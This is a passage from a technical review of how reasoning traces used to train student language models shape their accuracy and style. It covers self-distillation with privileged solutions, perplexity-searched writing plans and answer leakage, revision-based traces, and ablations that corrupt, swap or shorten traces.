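To test whether these gains come from the student learning what the solution teaches, two studies gave the scoring copy the solution to a different problem. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, told the copy that the other problem was only an example. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. The last row comes from Shrestha and Tessier's *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026).

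| Test | Before training | Matching solution | Another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.5% | 45.0% | 55.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.0% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| HMMT 2025 | 11.8% | 16.2% | 25.6% |
| Average of four mathematics sets | 35.6% | 59.5% | 67.6% |

The wrong solution worked better in every row. The content still matters somewhat, since Ichihara and colleagues found that physics examples lowered accuracy and left many responses stuck in repetition.

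He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, trace the effect to a detail of the loss. Zhao and colleagues had found that stylistic words, such as those that link reasoning steps, dominated training, so they put a ceiling on how much any one token can add to the loss. A token above the ceiling no longer pulls the student toward the teacher. He and colleagues show that, with the very low ceiling they examined (10^−7), the student is in effect training toward a different target:

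$$\text{target}(v) = \begin{cases} Q\,\pi_\theta(v) & \text{if token } v \text{ is above the ceiling} \\ T(v) + Q\,\pi_\theta(v) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $Q$ is the total probability that the teacher gives to tokens above the ceiling. In the remainder example, 4 is above the ceiling, so $Q$ is 0.98. The target for 4 is 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.588, and the target for 6 is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.412. The student started at 0.6 and 0.4, so training moves it slightly toward the mistake.

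Moving the student away from the teacher can help because a teacher that has the solution rarely uses words like "wait". The student then hesitates and checks its work more. Without the ceiling, Qwen3-1.7B moved toward the teacher, its responses shrank from about 3,900 to 2,500 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to 9.4%. With the ceiling, Qwen3-8B's responses grew from about 5,800 to 13,200 tokens and its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6%.

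He and colleagues then trained models to move away from the teacher. Qwen3-8B reached 73.3%, and still reached 71.5% when the teacher saw solutions to unrelated problems. A stronger push away from the teacher lengthened responses until they hit the 32,000-token limit, and accuracy fell to zero because no attempt finished.

These models had thinking mode off. With it on, Qwen3-8B already scored 75.8% on AIME 2024 in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so much of the gain is probably long reasoning that the model could already do. This explanation fits Zhao and colleagues' own results less well, because they tested with thinking mode on. But when Ichihara and colleagues repeated that set-up with Qwen3-1.7B, a different problem's solution again worked about as well as the matching one (both 55.4% on AIME 2024), and some of the improvement appeared with no solution at all.

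Nobody has run the equivalent control on DAIL, whose loss also pushes the student away from a copy with privileged information. Some of DAIL's gain could come from that push, regardless of what the solutions contain. Answer hints failed on the same 417 problems, which is modest evidence that the experts' methods matter, but the student was trained on those traces with ordinary SFT, without the contrastive loss. Repeating DAIL with only the answer in the teacher's prompt would be a fairer test.

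## Reconstructing reasoning for work that has no checkable answer

A request for a story or an essay has no reference answer, and a model will almost never reproduce a good existing text exactly. Even if it gave every token of a 500-token story a probability of 0.5, it would write that exact story about once in 10^150 attempts. Rejection sampling therefore needs a different test. One option is to measure how much a reasoning trace helps a model predict a text that people already consider good.

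Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, built a dataset this way. Given a request $x$ and a good text $y$, they search for the plan $z$ that minimises the perplexity of the text:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \text{PPL}(y \mid x, z), \qquad \text{PPL}(y \mid x, z) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

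### Improving a plan one segment at a time

The search has five steps:

1. A model reads the request and the finished text, and drafts a complete plan.
2. The model takes one segment of the plan and, with the text still in view, writes several alternatives.
3. A program puts each alternative into the plan and computes the perplexity of the text.
4. The alternative with the lowest perplexity replaces the segment, unless the original scored better.
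5. The process repeats until the perplexity reaches a target or the rounds run out.

Suppose the first plan gives the text a perplexity of 12.0, and three rewrites of its second segment give 12.3, 11.9 and 11.6. The search keeps the rewrite that gives 11.6 and continues from there. The perplexity can never rise, and the model doesn't have to write a new story to test a plan.

Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for the search. Their texts came from an online forum for story prompts, out-of-copyright books and existing collections of chatbot requests. For the books, GPT-4o generated a request that each opening might have answered. The resulting dataset, DeepWriting-20K, has 20,000 traces for 16,000 different requests.

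Wang and colleagues prompt the model to think aloud in the first person, avoid the past tense and use phrases such as "Hmm, maybe" and "Wait, that's a bit". The model therefore expresses doubt about choices already made in the finished text. Early student models fell into repetitive thinking, so the team added two filters. One removes traces in which these phrases continue into the last tenth, because a student might learn never to stop. The other removes traces that repeat short word sequences too often.

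### What the benchmarks and ablations found

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 37,000 examples to produce DeepWriter-8B. The examples combined their own traces with public ones for mathematics, programming and science. LongBench-Write tests the writing of very long texts. HelloBench has separate sets for open questions and text generation, and the WritingBench column averages scores across six kinds of writing.

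| Model | LongBench-Write | HelloBench questions | HelloBench generation | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 83.7 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 89.3 | 82.9 | 88.3 | 60.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 97.8 | 83.9 | 93.2 | 78.7 |
| LongWriter-8B | 76.5 | 80.1 | 82.6 | 53.0 |
| DeepWriter-8B | 91.3 | 82.6 | 87.5 | 71.8 |

The 19-point lead over LongWriter-8B on WritingBench is weak evidence of the traces' effect, because LongWriter-8B started from an older Llama model. All the scores also come from model judges. Claude 3.7 graded LongBench-Write and WritingBench, and gave its own outputs the highest score on both.

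The ablations are a better guide because they change one part of the recipe at a time. The last column gives scores on the literature and arts part of WritingBench.

| Training data | LongBench-Write | HelloBench questions | HelloBench generation | WritingBench | Literature and arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 91.3 | 82.6 | 87.5 | 71.8 | 70.6 |
| Without the 20,000 traces | 82.9 | 70.9 | 73.7 | 62.7 | 57.7 |
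| First drafts of plans, no search | 83.2 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 68.0 | 65.7 |
| Without "Hmm" and "Wait" | 87.0 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 69.3 | 62.0 |
| Fewer long traces | 90.4 | 82.3 | 84.1 | 69.5 | 67.5 |
| Fewer short traces | 89.3 | 81.1 | 82.2 | 70.1 | 66.9 |
| Without literature and arts data | 88.8 | 81.7 | 85.3 | 70.8 | 69.8 |

Removing the 20,000 traces lowered scores the most, but it also removed the good texts that came with them. No run trains on the requests and texts alone, so the experiment cannot show how much the plans contributed. The run without the search is more informative because it keeps the texts and only swaps the refined plans for their first drafts. The search added 3.8 points on WritingBench and 8.1 on LongBench-Write, where the first drafts gave almost no benefit.

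Removing the hesitation phrases lowered the literature and arts score by 8.5 points, more than removing the literature and arts data did. Without the phrases, the student relied on a few stock expressions such as "first" and "next". The phrases may help by prompting the model to consider alternatives, though a model judge might also just prefer the resulting texts.

### A copy of the text would win the search

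The search maximises a quantity that Peng and colleagues treat as a warning sign, probabilistic anchoring, or the share of a text's surprisal that the trace removes. Surprisal per token is the logarithm of perplexity, so for the same model the score can be written as

$$A_{\text{prob}} = 1 - \frac{\log \text{PPL}(y \mid x, z)}{\log \text{PPL}(y \mid x)}$$

before limiting it to the range from 0 to 1. The denominator is fixed for a given request and text. Lowering the perplexity and raising the anchoring score are therefore the same thing. If a useful plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 12, the score is 0.17. If the "plan" is a copy of the text and lowers the perplexity to 1.05, the score is 0.98. Peng and colleagues in fact use the response itself, placed where the reasoning should be, as their reference case for severe leakage.

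A plan can also leak without copying any sentences. The two plans below are for a made-up story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter.

> **Plan (illustration).** A letter addressed to her would only bring news. If it is addressed to the previous keeper, she has to decide whether to open it, and the story can be built around that decision.
>
> **Word list (illustration).** Marta, kerosene, gull, 1962, brother, apology, unlit, brass.

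The word list contains no reasoning, but it might lower the perplexity more, because names and dates are among the hardest tokens to predict. Peng and colleagues built a similar control by adding an unordered list of terms from the answer to an ordinary forward trace. They designed it to increase probabilistic anchoring while keeping the answer's influence on each token of the trace low.

What the search leaves out is how likely a writer would be to come up with the plan from the request. The posterior distribution from Bayes' rule, which rejection sampling draws from, depends on both terms of

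$$\log \pi(z, y \mid x) = \log \pi(z \mid x) + \log \pi(y \mid x, z)$$

and the search uses only the second. Suppose the story has 1,000 tokens and a perplexity of 20 without a plan, which is a total surprisal of about 2,996 nats. A 300-token plan with a surprisal of 1.5 nats per token costs 450 and reduces the story's surprisal to 2,485, for a total of 2,935. A copy costs 2,996 to write and leaves 49, for a total of 3,045. By this measure the plan is better than no plan, and the copy is worse, because it only moves the surprise from the text to the trace.

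Adding the first term would create a different problem, because it would penalize long exploratory traces heavily and empty ones not at all. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward forward traces for raising the log-probability of a reference answer. With long answers, including mathematical proofs, the traces became very short even without such a penalty, and the models did no better than with SFT on the answers alone. Measures that kept the traces long lowered performance. Traces written without access to a long text seem to help little in predicting it, so much of the perplexity reduction in Wang and colleagues' search may come from details the planner took from the text.

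### Whether the safeguards are enough

Wang and colleagues try to prevent copying. Their first prompt includes the pledge "I will NOT copy the solution", and in the prompt for rewriting a segment they ask that any draft in the plan be neither too vague nor a direct copy. But in the rewriting prompt they also ask for specific content and show the model the target text. The search then selects the version that makes that text most predictable. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, telling a model to hide the answer barely changed how much the trace revealed about it, and those experiments had no search favoring traces that reveal more.

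Neither data filter compares the plan with the text. The target perplexity and the limit on rounds restrict how far the search can go, and the model has to generate a leaking segment before the search can select it. These limits probably prevent outright copies, but a plan can still pick up names, facts and turns of phrase a few at a time. A simple check would be to measure the word overlap between plan and text before and after the search, and to compare the refined plans with word lists that lower the perplexity by the same amount.

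Leakage also matters less in fiction than in mathematics. A student that has to write "12" in the remainder problem without a reason will often get the number wrong, but it can give the lighthouse keeper any name. It can also draft a story in its reasoning and then improve it, so even a plan close to a draft may teach a useful habit. The risk is greater for reports and academic writing, where a plan that states facts without showing where they came from could teach the student to invent them.

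### Testing a trace on a different text

A plan that contains real insight should be useful beyond the text it came from. *Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to predict what a particular person will say next. In the paper's example, someone orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" is consistent with the order but would explain ordering water just as well. "I like orange juice" explains the specific choice, and it is the better explanation because it will help to predict the person's next order. It also reveals the current order almost completely, so revealing the target does not in itself make a trace bad.

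Recon generates four explanations for each remark, using a prompt that includes the remark but says not to reveal it. A model then tries to reconstruct the remark from the conversation and each explanation in turn, and a judge picks the explanation that gives the closest match. The selected explanations become examples in a prompt for predicting different remarks by the same person, so copying an answer from them would help little.

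The data came from US Supreme Court hearings, questions to British prime ministers, podcasts and Reddit. Predictions based on the selected explanations beat those based on a single unselected one in 54.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. The figure was 52.1% with a judge from another model family, and 60.7% on 100 pairs judged by two people who did not know which method was which. The gain is small, but it appeared in a fairer test than the one used for the perplexity search. Zhu and colleagues caution that success at reconstruction does not show that a trace matches what the person was thinking.

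### Keeping the trace that best predicts a purchase

Recommendation lies between mathematics and writing, because a shopper's next purchase is known but several others would have been reasonable. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2027), in *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, had GPT-5.4 write five traces for each shopper's purchase history. They score a trace by how much it raises the log-probability of the item $y$ that the shopper bought next, given the history $h$:

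$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid h, z) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

They keep the highest-scoring trace if its score is positive. They then train the model with SFT on the selected traces, followed by reinforcement learning. The table compares three selection rules on video games by NDCG@10, a ranking score that is 1 when the right item comes first and 0 when it is outside the top ten.

| Trace kept | NDCG@10 |
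|---|---|
| One of the five at random | 0.0587 |
| The first with a positive score | 0.0594 |
| The one with the highest score | 0.0746 |

Requiring an improvement made almost no difference, because 94% of the traces passed. The benefit came from ranking the traces. Choosing the best-scoring trace from three candidates instead of five gave 0.0614, so more candidates may help further.

The high pass rate is somewhat suspect. The average trace for video games raised the log-probability of the right item by 3.16, which multiplies the probability by about 24. But after SFT, when the model had to write its own traces, it scored 0.0225, below the 0.0416 of SASRec, an older recommender that does no reasoning. Leakage of the right item into the traces would produce this pattern, and the paper does not specify whether GPT-5.4 had access to the purchase. Alternatively, the gain may be large because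 the scoring model had learned to make each prediction after a trace and did unusually badly without one. Reinforcement learning then raised the result to 0.0746, so the traces were at least a useful starting point.

*P2S*, a method described in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), uses a similar rule for traces that were definitely generated with the reference answer visible. It keeps the trace that gives that answer the highest likelihood.

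### Adding real revisions

Another difficulty is that reasoning may not help writing much. *R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning. Each cell in the table gives the score without reasoning, then the score with it.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek V3.1 and R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 78.2 → 79.1 | 71.2 → 71.8 | 78.8 → 79.0 |
| HelloBench | 79.8 → 80.4 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 77.4 → 78.0 |
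| MATH-500 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 86.8 → 96.4 | 92.2 → 98.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.6 → 73.9 | 20.9 → 67.3 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

A judge's score isn't directly comparable to a percentage of correct answers, but the contrast is too large for this to explain all of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled most steps in the writing traces as planning, and very few as the checking and backtracking that helped in mathematics.

Liu and colleagues therefore built traces around actual revisions. A writer model produces a draft, and a judge model scores it against a marking scheme and comments on its faults. The writer model rewrites the comments as first-person reasoning, again with phrases such as "Wait, I found that", and revises the draft. The revision stays in the trace only if it scores higher than the draft. In one example, a plan for a shopping centre's anniversary scheduled a celebrity event and a light show in the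 same space at the same time, and the revision moved the light show to the evening.

Here "Wait" introduces a fault in a draft the writer actually produced, rather than a doubt about a finished text. The student still has to find such faults without the judge's comments or the marking scheme, so some of the mismatch between writer and student remains. To discourage empty reflection, Liu and colleagues add a reward during reinforcement learning. The reward is +1 if the reflection identifies a real problem, the proposed fix suits the marking scheme and the final text applies it, and −1 otherwise. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised the WritingBench score from 82.2 to 83.8 and shortened the traces by about 20%.

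They also tested Wang and colleagues' method, so their study is the closest thing to an independent replication. The last two columns come from a test of research reports and show how many key points a report covers and how many it contradicts.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | WritingBench | Key points covered | Key points contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 71.8 | 63.8 | 2.6 |
| Reverse-Engineered Reasoning | 73.1 | 60.0 | 4.9 |
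| R²-Write, final texts only | 76.7 | 65.7 | 2.6 |
| Traces from a larger reasoning model | 78.8 | 66.4 | 2.5 |
| R²-Write, texts and traces | 80.7 | 70.1 | 2.3 |

Reverse-Engineered Reasoning gained only 1.3 points over the standard model on WritingBench, but 3.1 on HelloBench. If the tested model started from the pre-trained version of Qwen3-8B, as DeepWriter-8B did, matching Alibaba's fully trained model is a better result than it looks. The rise in contradictions could mean that leaked facts taught the model to invent details, but the training data also contained far more fiction than research reports, which could have the same effect.

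Ordinary forward traces from the larger model did much better, so a developer with access to a strong reasoning model has little reason to use the perplexity search. Comparing the two R²-Write rows fills the gap in Wang and colleagues' ablations. Training on the improved texts alone added 4.9 points to the standard model, and including the traces added another 4.0, so the reasoning contributes something beyond the better texts, at least for this method.

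### What human readers preferred

Nearly all of this evidence depends on model judges, which may favour the qualities that other models put into the training data. Liu and colleagues asked three experts to review model judges' scores for 100 texts, and the experts agreed with about 90% of the scores. But they saw each score and its justification before deciding, which makes agreement more likely. They also did not compare the trained models' writing.

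People reconstructed the reasoning in a related dataset, *COIG-Writer* (2025). A hundred trained students worked backwards from 1,665 Chinese texts, inventing a request for each and describing the decisions that might have led to the text. Researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this data together with 20,000 general examples. In blind comparisons with a model trained only on the general examples, human evaluators preferred its writing 62.75% of the time in Chinese and 46.46% of the time in English. Training on the 1,665 examples alone lowered the Chinese figure to 35.78%. Like DeepWriting-20K, the dataset adds new texts and new reasoning together, and no training run separates their effects.

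Expert readers also strongly preferred the stories in Gurung and Lapata's *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), which uses a perplexity reward but does not show the planner the chapter it is planning. The model plans the next chapter of a real book, and reinforcement learning rewards plans that make the actual chapter easier to predict. According to *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), the planner sees a summary of the story so far, character descriptions, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It therefore cannot copy the chapter's sentences, and it plans from the same kinds of input in training and in use. The synopsis narrows down what the next chapter could contain, which may also explain why these plans remained useful while the traces in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments shrank.

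## How training traces shape a model's reasoning style

Wang and colleagues put phrases such as "Hmm, maybe" into their writing traces, and their student did worse at literary writing without them. But phrases are only one of the things a student can copy. The forward trace for the 7^100 problem contains the correction "Wait, 12 × 8 is 96, not 94." A student could learn four different things from it:

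- a surface phrase, "Wait"
- the order and linking of steps, because the correction follows the slip and the next step uses the corrected remainder
- a habit, checking a product before relying on it
- the content, the fact that 12 × 8 is 96

Ordinary traces contain all four. To separate their effects, researchers change one, leave the others as they are, and train a student model on the result.

### Changing the content or the order of the steps

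Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on several damaged versions of a set of 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. In some versions they changed the content by using traces with wrong answers, replacing digits at random, or removing phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again". In others they split each trace into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems, leaving the written solution after the trace intact. They averaged each fine-tuned model's accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

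| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All hesitation phrases removed | 63.0% |
| A third of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

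Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters a lot and the content of its individual steps very little. The evidence about structure is strong, since training on the shuffled traces brought no improvement even though they contain every fact and phrase of the originals. The model trained on them had learned phrases such as "Alternatively" and "Wait" without their function, and it opened over 92% of its responses with one, before there was anything to reconsider.

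The experiment shows that a student can tolerate many scattered errors, but not that the content of the traces is unimportant. When 70% of the digits are random, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (30% left alone, plus 7% where the random choice happens to match), while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A student that favours likely tokens can therefore still calculate correctly. When every digit is random, the traces contain no usable arithmetic, and accuracy collapses. Traces with wrong answers can also contain many sound steps.

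Small differences in the table may also be due to chance. AIME 2024, one of the four benchmarks, has 30 problems, so one problem changes the average by 0.8 points. Removing 20%, 50% and 100% of the hesitation phrases gave scores of 62.3%, 65.9% and 63.0%, which are too irregular to reflect the amount removed.

Removing an opening word such as "Wait" leaves the correction intact, as in "12 × 8 is 96, not 94". Confident traces, including many answer-conditioned ones, tend to omit the correction itself. This difference can explain why removing phrases had a small effect, while Kim and colleagues found that a model lost much of its accuracy after training on short, confident traces.

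Student models also pick up phrases easily, so the phrases are poor evidence that a model is really checking its work. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces used logical connectors and human-sounding words much as R1 did on AIME 2024 problems. Li and colleagues trained a student on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted. Compared with the same model before training, it used hesitation phrases 45 times as often and wrote nine times as much, but was less accurate.

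### Checking and backtracking as habits

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studied four habits: checking results, backtracking from failed approaches, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. It used Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

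Gandhi and colleagues gave two 3-billion-parameter models the same reinforcement learning. Both started with low accuracy, but Qwen-2.5-3B rose to about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B only to about 30%. Before training, Qwen showed the four habits much more often than Llama, especially checking and backtracking. To test whether this caused the difference in accuracy, they fine-tuned Llama on Countdown traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to demonstrate chosen habits, and then repeated the reinforcement learning.

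Llama now matched or beat Qwen, and it did equally well when every solution in the fine-tuning set was wrong. Two control sets had no reasoning habits to copy. One left the reasoning empty, and the other filled it with placeholder tokens to the same length as the real traces. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% with these sets, so longer output alone did not help.

However, much of the arithmetic and reasoning in the wrong Countdown solutions may have been right. For example, "30 × 4 is 120, which is too high" is true and useful even if the attempt never reaches the target of 32. Every training set that demonstrated habits included backtracking, so the experiment cannot show whether the other three habits would have been enough without it.

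When the traces demonstrated all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing out checks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found one that worked. It kept the habit of checking but dropped the phrases, the reverse of what happened with Li and colleagues' shuffled traces.

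Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether the habits had to come from Countdown examples. They selected mathematical web pages that showed the habits, had a model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of this text. After reinforcement learning, Llama did about as well as Qwen. Training on the same amount of mathematical text with few of the habits helped only to a limited extent.

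In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) report similar results for fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. They identified structures and wordings common in successful reasoning and built synthetic traces to imitate them. Models trained on these did about as well as models trained on traces from reasoning models, and training still helped when the synthetic traces led to wrong answers. But their definition of "style" includes both the structure of the reasoning and its wording, so the result doesn't separate the effects of the two.

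Some researchers use style to make traces less useful for training. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) aim to reword traces so that they stay informative for human readers but are harder for a student model to learn from. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) uses several styles, including dense jargon and a "dead-end" style in which the model states a specific wrong answer, retracts it and starts again. The dead-end style imitates backtracking, but the model chooses the wrong method on purpose, so the trace contains no real reason for trying it. The paper warns that pushing a model harder towards a style can make it less accurate, so any harm to student models could come partly from extra mistakes in the traces.

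### Complete traces from the wrong problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested an extreme case by giving each problem a trace from a different problem. They trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each a 30-by-30 grid. Each example contained a maze, a trace of the standard search algorithm A*, and a correct path. The trace lists the cells the algorithm considers, so a program can check every line. In the swapped data, each maze had its own correct path but another maze's trace.

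The table gives the share of new mazes in which the model found a correct path. Wilson and depth-first mazes have no loops, but random-wall and random-walk mazes can have them.

| Training data | Wilson | Depth-first | Random-walk | Random-wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, no traces | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
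| Random-wall mazes, correct traces | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random-wall mazes, swapped traces | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace, but they usually found correct paths at least as often as the models trained on correct traces. They must have derived the paths from the mazes themselves, because the traces were unrelated to them. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that traces need to be consistent rather than correct. In a smaller experiment, swapping a few of the traces lowered accuracy, but swapping nearly all of them returned it to the original level or higher. This may be because a model trained on mixed data cannot learn when to rely on the trace.

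This does not explain why irrelevant traces worked so much better than none. The extra tokens may have let the models do more computation before stating a path. Gandhi and colleagues' placeholder tokens brought no such benefit, though their task and training were different.

The results with swapped mazes also seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues, whose student did worse with steps from other problems (44.5%) than with no steps (49.5%). But Li and colleagues mixed steps from many problems, so the steps in a trace didn't follow from one another, whereas a swapped A* trace is a complete, orderly search of another maze. The maze models also saw about 100 times as many examples, which gave them more opportunity to learn to ignore the trace. Pre-training alone cannot account for the difference, because Valmeekam and colleagues got largely the same results when they fine-tuned the pre-trained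 Qwen3-8B on mazes. A direct test would be to fine-tune Li and colleagues' student on mathematics problems paired with complete traces from other problems.

Further reinforcement learning improved the maze models' answers but not necessarily their traces. For the model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes, accuracy on that type of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while trace validity fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

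### What the student can already do

Bad traces probably do the least harm when the student already has the skill the problems require. That skill is simple arithmetic in Countdown and, in Li and colleagues' experiments, the mathematics that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct learned before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues got most of the benefit of good traces by changing under 5% of the model's parameters, which suggests that the model was learning how to use its knowledge rather than learning much new mathematics.

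A further test compared fine-tuned students with repeated attempts by the same models before fine-tuning. A single answer from a fine-tuned student was about as accurate as the best of 2 to 16 attempts by the original model. Llama-3.1-8B solved under 10% of OlympiadBench problems even with eight attempts, and fine-tuning on correct long traces improved it only slightly. Long traces therefore seem mainly to help a student find answers it could already reach with several tries.

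The maze models are an exception because they began with no skills. They could ignore the traces only because their 500,000 examples also contained correct paths, which taught them the task. In the 7^100 problem, a student that has not learned that remainders repeat has nothing comparable to learn from. If the trace gives a random number where it should give 12, the habit of checking will not teach the student that remainders repeat.

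Correct solutions alone are not enough to teach the habits, though. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on short solutions from NuminaMath instead of long traces. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 70.4% on MATH-500 and from 16.7% to 13.3% on AIME 2024. Training on the long traces raised accuracy to 89.2% on MATH-500 and 40.0% on AIME 2024.

The student trained on long traces also wrote more on harder benchmarks, averaging 3,972 tokens on MATH-500 and 15,902 on AIME 2024. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that this reflects a useful habit of spending more effort where the problem requires it. The paper compares the length of models' reasoning with the time people take on the same problems. Among the teacher models, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.64. Students fine-tuned on teacher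 traces copied the length of those traces, but their own length tracked difficulty much less closely.

Familiarity with the problems may explain the difference. Valmeekam and colleagues measured a maze's difficulty by the length of its A* trace. The length of the model's own traces had a rank correlation of 0.98 with difficulty on mazes like those in training, but only 0.02 on random-wall mazes. The model had learned how long traces usually are for one kind of maze, but this did not carry over to another. In *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that SFT teaches format more than mathematical understanding, because fine-tuned models can fail when the input changes slightly.

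### Shortening the trace

Long traces take a lot of compute to train on, and students that learn from them write long answers. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) tested how much accuracy is lost when another model shortens the traces before training. Two teachers each wrote about 283,000 correct traces. Two other models then shortened these to 9% to 21% of their original length on average, keeping the essential steps. The table gives overall accuracy for students trained on one teacher's data with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

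| Student | Original traces | Shortened by Llama-70B | Shortened by Ministral-14B | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.8% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 78.1% |

Students trained on the original traces performed best in all 14 comparisons between original and shortened traces. Those trained on the better shortened version scored 2 to 8 points lower, but students trained on shortened traces wrote 3 to 19 times less. The trade may be worthwhile for a developer who pays per token.

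The rewriting itself usually helped too. Griot and colleagues also cut the original traces off at the length of the Ministral versions. This worked substantially worse than rewriting for Llama-3.1-8B and for the smallest student with LoRA, but was competitive with rewriting for the larger students.

The loss from shortening could well be greater on hard problems. Nearly 60% of the questions that Griot and colleagues gave the teachers came from a single collection of multiple-choice medical questions, and most of the others were also multiple choice. Some students trained on original traces reached the 8,192-token limit on up to 15% of questions, so a higher limit might have increased their lead.

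In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) got better results by removing a block of text from the middle of reasoning traces. Their method keeps the beginning and end of each trace verbatim and removes about 20% of the dataset's tokens. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500.

| Student and source of traces | Full trace | Beginning only | End only | Beginning and end |
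|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, s1.1 | 73.5% | 73.7% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, OpenThoughts | 65.8% | 62.2% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, OpenThoughts | 59.0% | 58.2% | 52.7% | 60.0% |

The gains over full traces are only 1 to 2 points, and some of that may come from a length limit. In the s1.1 experiments, Hwang and colleagues cut full traces off at 20,000 tokens, so the longest ones lost their endings, while the traces with part of the middle removed kept theirs. The safer conclusion is that removing part of the middle did no harm.

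By contrast, Li and colleagues' student model lost 4 points when they deleted a third of the steps, possibly because the deletions broke the reasoning in many places. If they chose the steps at random, deleting a third of a 100-step trace would leave about 22 separate gaps. Deleting one block leaves a single gap, and everywhere else each step still follows from the one before it.

Hwang and colleagues argue that the middle of a trace is largely redundant, because it often contains repeated checks and abandoned approaches. A model attends little to the middle when it writes the final answer. Replacing the middle with a model's own text also changed the answer's perplexity only from 1.54 to 1.52, while replacing the beginning or end raised it to 1.56 or 1.58. These tests measure what a model needs to state an answer that has already been found. A student model also has to learn how to find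 one, and abandoned approaches may be more useful for that. The 80% of the text that remains probably still contains many of them.

### Training with summaries, reconstructions or no reasoning

A summary leaves out more than a shortened trace does. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, as reported by O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, compared students trained on exact reasoning traces with students trained on high-level summaries. The students learned coding and defensive security tasks through SFT and a small amount of reinforcement learning, and those trained on exact traces did better. This agrees with Griot and colleagues' results and suggests that a little reinforcement learning does not make up for the missing detail. OpenAI uses the finding to justify protecting its models' reasoning, so it has an interest in the result, and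 the size of the advantage matters more here than its direction.

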